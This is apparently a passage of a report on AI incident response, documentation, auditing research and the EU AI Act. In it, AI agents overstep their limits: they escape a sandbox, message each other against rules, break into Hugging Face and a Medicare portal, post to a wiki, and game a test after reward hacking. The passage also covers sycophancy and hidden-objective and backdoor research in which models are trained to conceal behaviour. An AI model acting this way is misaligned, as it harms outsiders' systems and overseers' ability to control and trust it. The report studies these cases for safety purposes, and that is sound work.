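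This could have led testers to ask the model a set of factual questions, then ask them again after confidently stating a wrong answer. If the new version switched to the wrong answer more often than the old one, OpenAI would have had a measurement to weigh against the A/B results. Expert testers would also have known from the note what to look for, and someone might have tested the changes together for this effect.

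However, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had talked about the risk. The company had not turned that knowledge into a test that could stop the release. It is easy to write the perfect warning once the outcome is known, and a note with no owner and no pass mark might have gone unread.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, while looking for solutions to the test.

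Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but that it did not yet know which model was responsible. By then, Hugging Face had closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials. Because it published before establishing the full cause, users could protect their accounts at once.

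Logs were essential to Hugging Face's investigation. It used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the logs because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. An organisation that plans to investigate incidents with AI should check in advance that its chosen model will process such logs.

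OpenAI had missed several chances to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them.
- In late May, an internal team noticed this kind of messaging and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know about it.
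- On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let the tests resume before anyone understood what the messages meant.
- On 19 July, a security alert prompted a wider investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, after which on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI connected itself to the intrusion on 20 July, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

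The repairs of early July show why an investigation should come before a restart. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which also cleared the agents' messages. The visible symptom disappeared and the tests resumed, but by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again.

OpenAI traced the cause partly to training and partly to the test itself. Some agents had received high rewards in training after getting answers in ways they were not supposed to, which may have taught them to do so again. The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. A record of these unsolved tasks might have warned the testers where agents would be most likely to cheat, although this too is an inference made with hindsight.

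OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff had to find a reason to stop. But every false alarm they can't quickly explain will interrupt work, so the rule will be hard to sustain if most alarms are false.

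Outsiders have not fully confirmed this account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The warnings came earlier, in May and June, so the explanation of why staff missed them comes mainly from OpenAI.

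### The Medicare portal

A second incident began earlier and took much longer to emerge. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

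Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and messages that the government later released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the access by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. The July intrusion had prompted that review, so without Hugging Face the company might not have found the Medicare case. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

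Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date of the access. Measured in Australian time, the delay was just under 83 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, and at least 29 passed afterwards. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period. Shortening the second would have required someone with the authority to tell the victim and a deadline for doing so.

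The agency that ran the portal was also slow to respond. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency began to deal with the message. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and the public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the access. The retailer should send its contact at the supplier a test message to see how long a reply takes.

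| Incident | Began | OpenAI recognised it | OpenAI told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April, after 3 days | Within days |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July, after 9 days | By 21 July |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, after up to 54 days | 10 September, at least 29 days later |

Three cases from one company can't establish a typical delay, but the order of the delays is what one would expect. Millions of people used the flattering model and could complain about it, while the only outsiders watching OpenAI's internal agents were the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

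Staff also have to recognise an event as an incident. In early September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company had followed its security procedure for Hugging Face but had seen the wiki posts as a research finding. A definition based on effects would avoid this. If a system changes an outsider's property without permission, the organisation should treat the change as an incident, whichever team discovers it.

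OpenAI published a reporting framework on 16 September, with a slower track for cases that affect third parties. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

### Monitoring before release

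Both 2026 incidents happened during internal work, so monitoring customers' conversations would not have caught them. An agent that can reach the internet or use real tools can start to affect other people during training, though organisations usually assume this starts at release.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the intrusion. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this type of behaviour during the investigation and does not say whether the estimate depends on those improvements.

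It now requires such monitoring during all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This closes the gap exposed in July, at least for the most capable models.

The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its testers run thousands of conversations with a version of the assistant that can issue refunds. If that version is connected to the real payment system, a mistake in a test costs real money, and the monitors on the public website won't detect it. The retailer should connect the test version to a dummy payment account, log every tool call, and run its leak monitor on test conversations too. The same applies if staff use the assistant to answer colleagues' questions before customers can try it.

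### What incident databases add

Most organisations will have too few serious incidents of their own to learn from, and few channels for sharing them. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents. Shared databases partly address these problems by collecting cases from many organisations.

The retailer can use past incidents to improve its risk register. Its team guessed that training on customer ratings might make the assistant agree with false claims. The GPT-4o case had a similar cause, so it supports a high score for occurrence. It also supports a high score for detection difficulty, because the test sets and the trial users had both given good results. If the team found several cases of a failure it had never considered, it could add that failure to the register before its own customers encountered it.

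OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* collects developers' answers to questions about their risk management. One developer answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks. This one-word answer doesn't show how often the reports lead the developer to change a test.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, had indexed at least 1,361 incidents by mid-2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find cases in news articles and also includes hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not). The two totals therefore measure different things, and neither measures how often AI causes harm.

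The number of entries depends on several steps:

recorded incidents = harmful events × share discovered × share publicised × share that meets the criteria

Suppose there are 10,000 harmful events in a year. People discover 20 percent of them, journalists report 5 percent of those, and half of the reported cases meet a database's criteria, so the database gains 50 entries. If journalists become more interested and report 10 percent, it gains 100, although the amount of harm is the same. An increase in harm could also go unrecorded if fewer victims realised that an AI system was involved.

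A database's inclusion criteria can greatly affect how many incidents it records. In the first half of 2026, a database limited to legal cases with citations invented by AI gained five or six entries a day. At that rate, it would add as many cases in about eight months as the AI Incident Database had in total. Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The GPT-4o update could reasonably be recorded as a single incident or as one incident for each person it harmed.

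Relying on news coverage favours events that are dramatic, involve a famous company or happen where many journalists work. It also delays the count. Anyone who counted incidents in June 2026 would have missed the Medicare case, because the public did not learn of it until September. Small, frequent losses rarely make the news. If the retailer's assistant issued 50 unjustified refunds a day, the most the retailer will accept, it would issue more than 1,361 in 28 days without adding an entry to any database.

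The retailer should therefore search the databases for kinds of failure and their causes, but it should not base its occurrence scores on the databases' totals. A lack of recorded cases is particularly weak evidence that a failure is rare.

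## What goes wrong when documentation is missing

A dated list of changes let the retailer find out why its assistant gave the wrong answer about the lamp. If the retailer had written almost nothing down, the assistant would have behaved the same on its first day. But testers, monitoring staff and investigators would later have needed facts that nobody had recorded.

### Five failures

Testers work from a list of suspected failures, most of which come from the documentation. Some organisations automate part of this. Bagehorn and colleagues describe software that takes a written account of how an organisation will use a system, uses a language model to pick out the relevant risks, and helps users find benchmarks and remedies. If the retailer's account left out the refund tool, the software would be unlikely to list unjustified refunds as a risk. Similarly, testers who don't know that customers'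 ratings served as the reward may never test how the assistant responds to a customer who gets the returns rule wrong, so the assistant passes. Testers can't plan a test for a risk that hasn't occurred to them, though staff can also fail to test for a risk they do suspect, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

A missing record can also make a test result impossible to interpret. Suppose the testers take 1,000 questions from old customer chats, and the assistant answers 934 correctly. The testers don't know that 600 of the questions come from chats that the retailer used for fine-tuning. The assistant gets 99 percent of those right, but only 85 percent of the 400 new ones. Customers will mostly ask new questions, so they will get wrong answers about 15 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the test suggests. Without a list of the chats used in training, nobody can separate the two groups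 and tell how much of the score comes from memory.

Monitoring staff need to know what behaviour to expect. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Suppose the assistant pays a refund in 10 percent of conversations, and nobody has written down which orders qualify or what share the retailer expected. Staff will probably treat the first month as normal. If a tenth of those refunds were unjustified from the start, the fault becomes part of the baseline. The monitor will not raise an alarm while the fault continues, but may raise one when an engineer fixes it, because the share of conversations with a refund will drop to 9 percent.

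Investigators have a similar difficulty when they look for the cause of an incident. "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" another workshop participant asked. For the lamp, the team had three dated changes to check. Without that list, staff would have to remember what had changed, and they might not know about an edit by another department. If they remember ten changes that could be the cause, they can reverse them one at a time in ten attempts. But if either of two changes would produce the fault alone, reversing only one leaves the fault in place, and there are 45 pairs to try. They also can't rebuild an earlier version of the assistant if nobody kept it.

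Finally, missing documentation makes it hard to assign responsibility. Suppose a regulator asks why the retailer let an assistant that had learned to please customers issue payments to them. Each team says it approved only its own part. A manager may have considered the combination and accepted a loss of up to $550,000 a year, or nobody may have thought about it. The regulator would want to treat these cases differently, but without a dated approval it can't distinguish a manager who decided carefully from one who only claims to have done so. The blame may then fall on the engineer who last worked on the system.

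### Why tests and monitors miss the same faults

Monitoring can fail to make up for gaps in an organisation's tests, because both may miss faults that the documentation doesn't list. In a hypothetical system, the record lists some of the faults as suspected failures. Tests catch 90 percent of the listed faults and 20 percent of the unlisted ones. Monitoring then catches 80 percent of the remaining listed faults and 30 percent of the remaining unlisted ones. Together, they miss 2 percent of the listed faults and 56 percent of the unlisted ones.

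| | Listed | Unlisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record lists 80 faults** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Left after tests | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Left after monitoring | 1.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| **Record lists 40 faults** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Left after tests | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Left after monitoring | 0.8 | 33.6 | 34.4 |

When 80 faults are on the list, an average of 12.8 escape, of which 11.2 are unlisted. When only 40 are on the list, an average of 34.4 escape, even though the tests and monitors are equally good.

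Someone who knew only the overall success rates would expect a better result. With 80 faults listed, tests catch 76 percent of all faults. Monitoring would catch 70 percent if it had to deal with the original 100. If the two layers were independent, the number of escapes would be

100 × 0.24 × 0.30 = 7.2

The true figure is almost 80 percent higher. Tests mostly remove listed faults, which are also the ones monitoring is good at catching. Of the 24 faults that reach monitoring, 16 are unlisted, so monitoring catches only about 47 percent of the 24.

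The gap between the two figures depends on how differently each layer treats listed and unlisted faults. If *L* is the share of faults on the list,

extra escapes = 100 × *L*(1 − *L*) × (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.7 − 0.2)

The brackets with numbers give the difference between the miss rates for unlisted and listed faults, first for tests and then for monitoring. When *L* is 0.8, the result is 5.6, and adding this to 7.2 gives 12.8. The extra escapes would disappear if either layer caught both kinds of fault equally well. This is a reason to have some checks that don't depend on the register, such as reading random conversations.

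The calculation also suggests that effort is better spent adding faults to the list than improving the tests. Each added fault reduces the expected number of escapes by 0.54, so adding ten would prevent 5.4. If the retailer improved its tests until they caught 99 percent of the 80 listed faults, it would prevent only 1.44.

These rates are invented, and the calculation counts a leaked address and a clumsy greeting as one fault each. It also assumes that listing a fault makes testers more likely to catch it. But people may list the obvious faults, which testers would have found anyway. Adding an obscure fault to the list would then help less than the calculation implies. Experiments are needed to test whether knowing how a system was made helps people find its faults.

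### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a model trained with reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes that contain chocolate, so that it would exploit these supposed preferences. They then trained it to hide what it was doing.

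The model's objective was hard to recognise from its answers. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets one with chocolate has no reason to be suspicious. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outside reviewers could not detect these biases from the answers alone, because the biases were fictional. A reviewer who found a training document about reward models and chocolate would immediately have an explanation.

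The methods available in the game included testing the model's behaviour, analysing its training data and using interpretability tools, which examine its internal calculations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Shah and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data and that the team without it failed.

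Rao and colleagues use the same experiment to show why access to data matters, but they take their wording from Shah and colleagues' summary of it. Their account is consistent with three of the four teams succeeding, but it is weak evidence that missing data caused the fourth team's failure. Neither summary establishes that the failing team had everything else the others had, and the teams consisted of different people. Even if data made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team without data would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed.

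The experiment also tested access to data rather than to a written record. A developer who deliberately gave a model a hidden objective would be very unlikely to disclose it in a model card, but investigators could still find it in the training data. If an organisation keeps its data and records which data went into which model, investigators therefore have a way to find problems that nobody was willing or able to describe.

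### What automated auditors can find

Later research replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42 percent. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. This supports the idea that data helped the human teams, but data was not the only factor. The success rates may also be inflated, because Anthropic used the same game while developing the agents.

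Sheshadri and colleagues then tested a larger range of models, 56 in all. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deference to users who are wrong, or a slight preference for Russia's interests. They trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it, then trained all of them not to confess. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. None of the tools the researchers describe searches the training data.

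The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool. An auditor can therefore find many hidden behaviours without seeing how the developer trained the model. But the agent had ten guesses, and several of the behaviours, including flattery, appeared in ordinary answers, which made them easier to find than a behaviour such as adding chocolate to recipes.

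The results also varied greatly with the training method. The best tool starts many different pieces of text and lets the model continue them. It succeeded in over 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because continuing text resembles their training. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess it. On those models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent.

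An auditor who knew the training method could choose a better tool. If the developer had recorded that it fine-tuned the model on documents, the auditor could start with text completion. Without that information, the auditor would have to try every tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that a badly chosen one can make an agent perform worse.

This research weakens the claim that auditors need the training data, at least when a behaviour shows up in ordinary use. It gives much weaker evidence that they can do without the data when a developer has hidden the behaviour well. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate game in which access to only a model's answers was not enough to tell whether it was deliberately underperforming. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and often failed to use its tools properly, so more capable agents may do better.

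### When the data look harmless

In the hidden-objective experiment, someone who read the right training document could have understood the problem, but sometimes no document contains it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described one such case, subliminal learning, in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune another model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student often becomes more likely to say "cat", although its new training data contain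 no references to animals.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared starting point. If a student begins with the same internal settings as its teacher and learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, training can make it more like the teacher in other ways too. Later work found that much of the signal lies in a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes "divergence tokens", the rare positions in a list at which teachers with different traits would predict different numbers. Excluding these positions from training removes most of the effect.

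Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with different starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result between OLMo and Qwen models. For example, an OLMo model named tigers in 11.3 percent of its answers before training on numbers from a Qwen model that preferred tigers, and in 6.2 percent afterwards.

However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a weaker form of the effect can cross between models. They fine-tuned thousands of students on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal, and trained control students on numbers from models with no such preference. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median rise in those students' probability of naming it.

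| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting point, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting point and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows and the comparison of sizes come from Pythia, a family of small research models. The last row pairs Pythia with OLMo. Chance alone would rarely have put more than about 4 percent of those students above every control, so the small effect between architectures seems to be real.

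When a student model learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text, it would be risky for a developer to assume that data from an unrelated model is safe. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and that transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were built from the same model.

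Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a fragile product of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues observed it with full training, although only in a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

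Even a fragile effect of fine-tuning can cause trouble, because testers may miss it. One model trained by Nief and colleagues mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterward, it did so in 50.4 percent when it had the same standing instructions as during fine-tuning, but in only 12.9 percent when it had none. A tester who left out the instructions would have seen little sign of the preference for wolves, and would need a record of the fine-tuning to know which instructions to use.

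### Why origin can reveal what inspection cannot

Training on the same list of numbers can be harmless for one student model and change another. The outcome depends on both the model that wrote the list and the model that learns from it, so no one can predict it by inspecting the list alone.

Inspectors still face this difficulty when they know where the signal lies. To find divergence tokens, they have to compare the predictions of teachers with different traits, so they need to know which model the teacher was. Tang and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the numbers alone carried 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. An inspector could count the numbers, but would need to compare them with lists from an unbiased version of the teacher. Even then, they could not identify the teacher's trait, such as a love of elephants, from an unusual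 number of 7s.

A single line in the record naming the model and version that produced the data lets testers examine that model for unwanted traits and then look for the same traits in the student model.

Testing the teacher is not always enough. Tang and colleagues found that some teachers passed on much more to their students than others with similar preferences, depending on how the teacher's training documents expressed the preference. Teachers had more influence on their students when the documents stated the preference at the end rather than at the beginning. Ideally, the record would also cover the teacher's own training data, but few deployers could get that information from a supplier.

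Knowing that ordinary training data came from a related model is a reason to run a test, but it doesn't prove that the data will carry anything harmful. Researchers planted a strong preference, usually for an animal, in each of these teacher models, and most of the detailed work by Tang and colleagues used a model with only 160 million parameters. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, also passed between models through training data.

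Inspection can also miss dangerous items that anyone would recognise, because they are extremely rare. LAION-5B, released in 2022, is a collection of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a short description. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that it went offline in December 2023 after a researcher named Thiel found child sexual abuse material in it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports more than a thousand such images.

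LAION, which created the collection, issued a cleaned version in August 2024. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), LAION removed 2,236 links by comparing the collection with more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known illegal material, so that nobody at LAION had to open the images. Someone who looked at 10,000 random images from the original collection would have had about a 0.4 percent chance of seeing any that were removed.

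LAION had gathered the collection's links from a general crawl of the web, which was reason enough to expect some illegal images. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) cites earlier research that found explicit and harmful content in a smaller collection, LAION-400M.

LAION-5B is not a clear case of missing documentation, however, because the paper that introduced the collection, *LAION-5B* (2022), answers a long list of datasheet-style questions, including some about consent and possible harm. A reader could learn where the images came from, but someone still had to compare them with the lists of illegal material.

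Documentation was a bigger problem for the models trained on the collection. After the discovery, users of an image generator might have wanted to know whether its developer had trained it on LAION-5B. The developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen had disclosed that they used parts of it. But the model card for a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Users could not tell from this whether the discovery affected that model. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* suggests that developers may have become more secretive because of the scrutiny that LAION and others faced.

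### The case for testing without documentation

Outsiders have found serious faults in AI systems without the developers' records. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru gave photographs of people to three companies' gender-identification software and checked its answers. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but was never above 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Users of GPT-4o also noticed its flattery without needing a system card.

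If testers had to wait for documentation, a company could avoid scrutiny by not writing any. A company also decides what goes into its records but has much less control over what the public discovers by using its product. An organisation with a limited budget could reasonably prefer to spend it on more tests rather than on documentation.

Some risks arise only once people use a system. The retailer could not have documented in advance the exact story about a broken lamp that customers would share online to get refunds. Context specification might reveal that customers are likely to try something like this, but it depends on what the people interviewed can foresee.

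Documentation may even make testers less observant, and *AuditBench* contains some evidence for this. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some agents access to summaries of the 50 earlier conversations with the model that another auditing tool had selected as the most concerning or bizarre. In runs where agents read the summaries, they questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat. In half of these runs, they used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as a concern with self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Overall, agents with access to the summaries succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs, compared with 35.5 percent for agents with only chat.

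Auditors are also getting better at working without the developer's data. *Diff Mining* looks for words that a model became more likely to use after fine-tuning. In a public copy of the hidden-objective model, it found words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs, even though the model had been trained to hide those beliefs. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses the changes that fine-tuning made to a student model to identify the trait it picked up, without looking at the numbers it learned from.

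### How far the replies succeed

*Gender Shades* succeeded partly because the fault was common and easy to recognise. At an error rate of 34.7 percent, a test on ten photographs of darker-skinned women would have about a 99 percent chance of showing at least one mistake. A tester who tried ten conversations with the retailer's assistant would almost certainly miss a data leak that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. They would also miss a hidden objective if its only symptom were chocolate in a recipe. The objection still holds for frequent, visible faults, which testers can find without documentation and which can do a great deal of harm.

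Finding a fault is also only part of accountability. Buolamwini and Gebru could show that the software failed, but they could not tell from its answers alone which decision had caused the failure or who had made it. They also had to document their own test, labelling the people in the photographs by skin type and gender. Without those labels, they would have had only a single error rate for everyone. Outside testing can make up for some missing documentation, mainly by finding risks that nobody at the company suspected. It is less useful for tracing a cause, and it cannot show that anyone approved a risk.

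The new technical methods have a similar limit. Both compare a model with the one its developer started from, so an auditor has to know which model that was, which good documentation records, and be able to get a copy. The auditor also has to know where to look. *Diff Mining* found words for colours when it used Spanish or multilingual text, which matched a false belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. A note that the training data included claims about Spanish answers would have suggested that test immediately.

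Documentation written before release can't list risks that appear only in use, so the retailer has to rely on monitoring to find them. Once staff notice something odd, documentation helps because they can compare what they saw with the expected behaviour and the list of changes.

The worry about narrow attention is harder to judge. In *AuditBench*, agents with access to the summaries identified models that deferred to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they identified models with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. The summaries seem to have directed agents towards some behaviours at the expense of others. They also came from conversations that mostly involved high-stakes sabotage and did not cover how the model was trained, so they resemble a badly chosen list of risks more than a design record. In Boyd's small experiment,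 people who had a real datasheet were more likely to raise a problem without prompting.

The 100-fault calculation gives some idea of how strong the effect would have to be to make a record worse than none. With no record, every fault is unlisted and 56 escape. Suppose a record makes testers and monitoring staff focus so narrowly on listed faults that they never catch an unlisted one. If the record lists 80 faults, 21.6 escape, still far fewer than 56. If it lists only 40, 60.8 escape, and the retailer would have been better off without it. Under this extreme assumption, the record has to list about 45 of the 100 faults to be worth having.

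The record would do less damage if it only halved the chance of catching an unlisted fault at each stage. In that case, 46.7 faults would escape if it listed 40, and 16.9 if it listed 80. So an incomplete record is usually better than none, unless people treat it as complete.

We can also use the calculation to test the argument for spending the money on more tests. Suppose a team with no record spends the time it saves on exploratory testing, and its tests catch 50 percent of faults instead of 20 percent. With the same monitoring as before, 35 faults would escape, about as many as for a team whose record lists 40. To match a team whose record lists 80, its tests would have to catch about 82 percent of faults that nobody had predicted. That might be possible for a simple product with obvious faults, but it seems unlikely for an assistant that can read orders and pay refunds.

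The retailer can use both approaches. Most of its testers can work from the record, while a few test without having read it and write down what they find before talking to their colleagues. Those few then read the record and test again. The results from Anthropic's agents give some support to this arrangement. A single agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, and agents did better when they investigated separately and pooled their findings.

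## What laws and standards require

So far, the retailer has chosen what to document, test and monitor, and few laws would have required it to do much of this. The strictest rules apply to systems that can seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights, and to developers of the most powerful models. These rules usually don't cover a customer-support assistant.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

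The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most complete set of duties. Most of them fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal briefing, describes two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, while Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The retailer's assistant is in neither group, but the rail company's tool for ranking job applicants would be high-risk.

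The provider has to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, sets out the steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, estimates how serious they are (including under foreseeable misuse), and takes measures against them. It must also evaluate any further risks that appear in monitoring data, so the law requires problems that staff discover after release to go back into the risk assessment.

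Providers must test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. The retailer did the same when it set its limit of 0.1 percent for unjustified refunds. Article 9 doesn't specify any numbers and only requires a threshold to be appropriate to the system's purpose, so two providers of similar hiring tools could choose very different thresholds.

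European technical standards are supposed to make such requirements more specific, but they are late. Companies can already follow ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. Certification covers the organisation's procedures and does not establish how often a particular system fails.

Under the Act, the provider must also write technical documentation before release that covers the system's purpose, design, data and test results, and keep it up to date. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for deployers. The system must also log events automatically, partly so that the provider can monitor it.

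The provider has to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but providers and deployers need to keep the logs under their control for only six months, unless another law requires longer. An investigator examining a hiring tool after a year could therefore read how its developers designed it but might find no logs of its first six months of decisions. Bias in hiring can take that long to notice, because it may show only across hundreds of applicants. A company that reviews its hiring once a year should keep the logs for longer than the legal minimum.

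Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so a provider must decide what to monitor before it can finish the documentation. Deployers must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions, and tell the provider about any risks they find.

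Testers may need sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find out whether a system treats one group worse than another, but EU law restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it for this purpose in exceptional cases. One of the 2026 amendments extends this permission to deployers, and to providers of other systems, if the check is strictly necessary, no other data would work, and they record why they needed the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment does not require these additional organisations to carry out such checks.

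### When the European duties begin

As of December 2026, most duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They chose fixed dates, so another delay in the standards would not automatically postpone the duties.

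It is less clear whether the duties to monitor AI systems and report incidents already apply. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include risk management and technical documentation, but not Chapter IX, which covers monitoring and incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, therefore records both duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products.

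These duties seem likely to have no practical effect until the other rules begin, although the text could be read literally to mean that they take effect sooner. The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If the duties applied now, providers would also be monitoring compliance with requirements that do not apply yet.

A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date has to meet the Act's requirements for such systems only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, which explain the law's reasoning, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling the unchanged version for years without meeting these requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030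 in any case.

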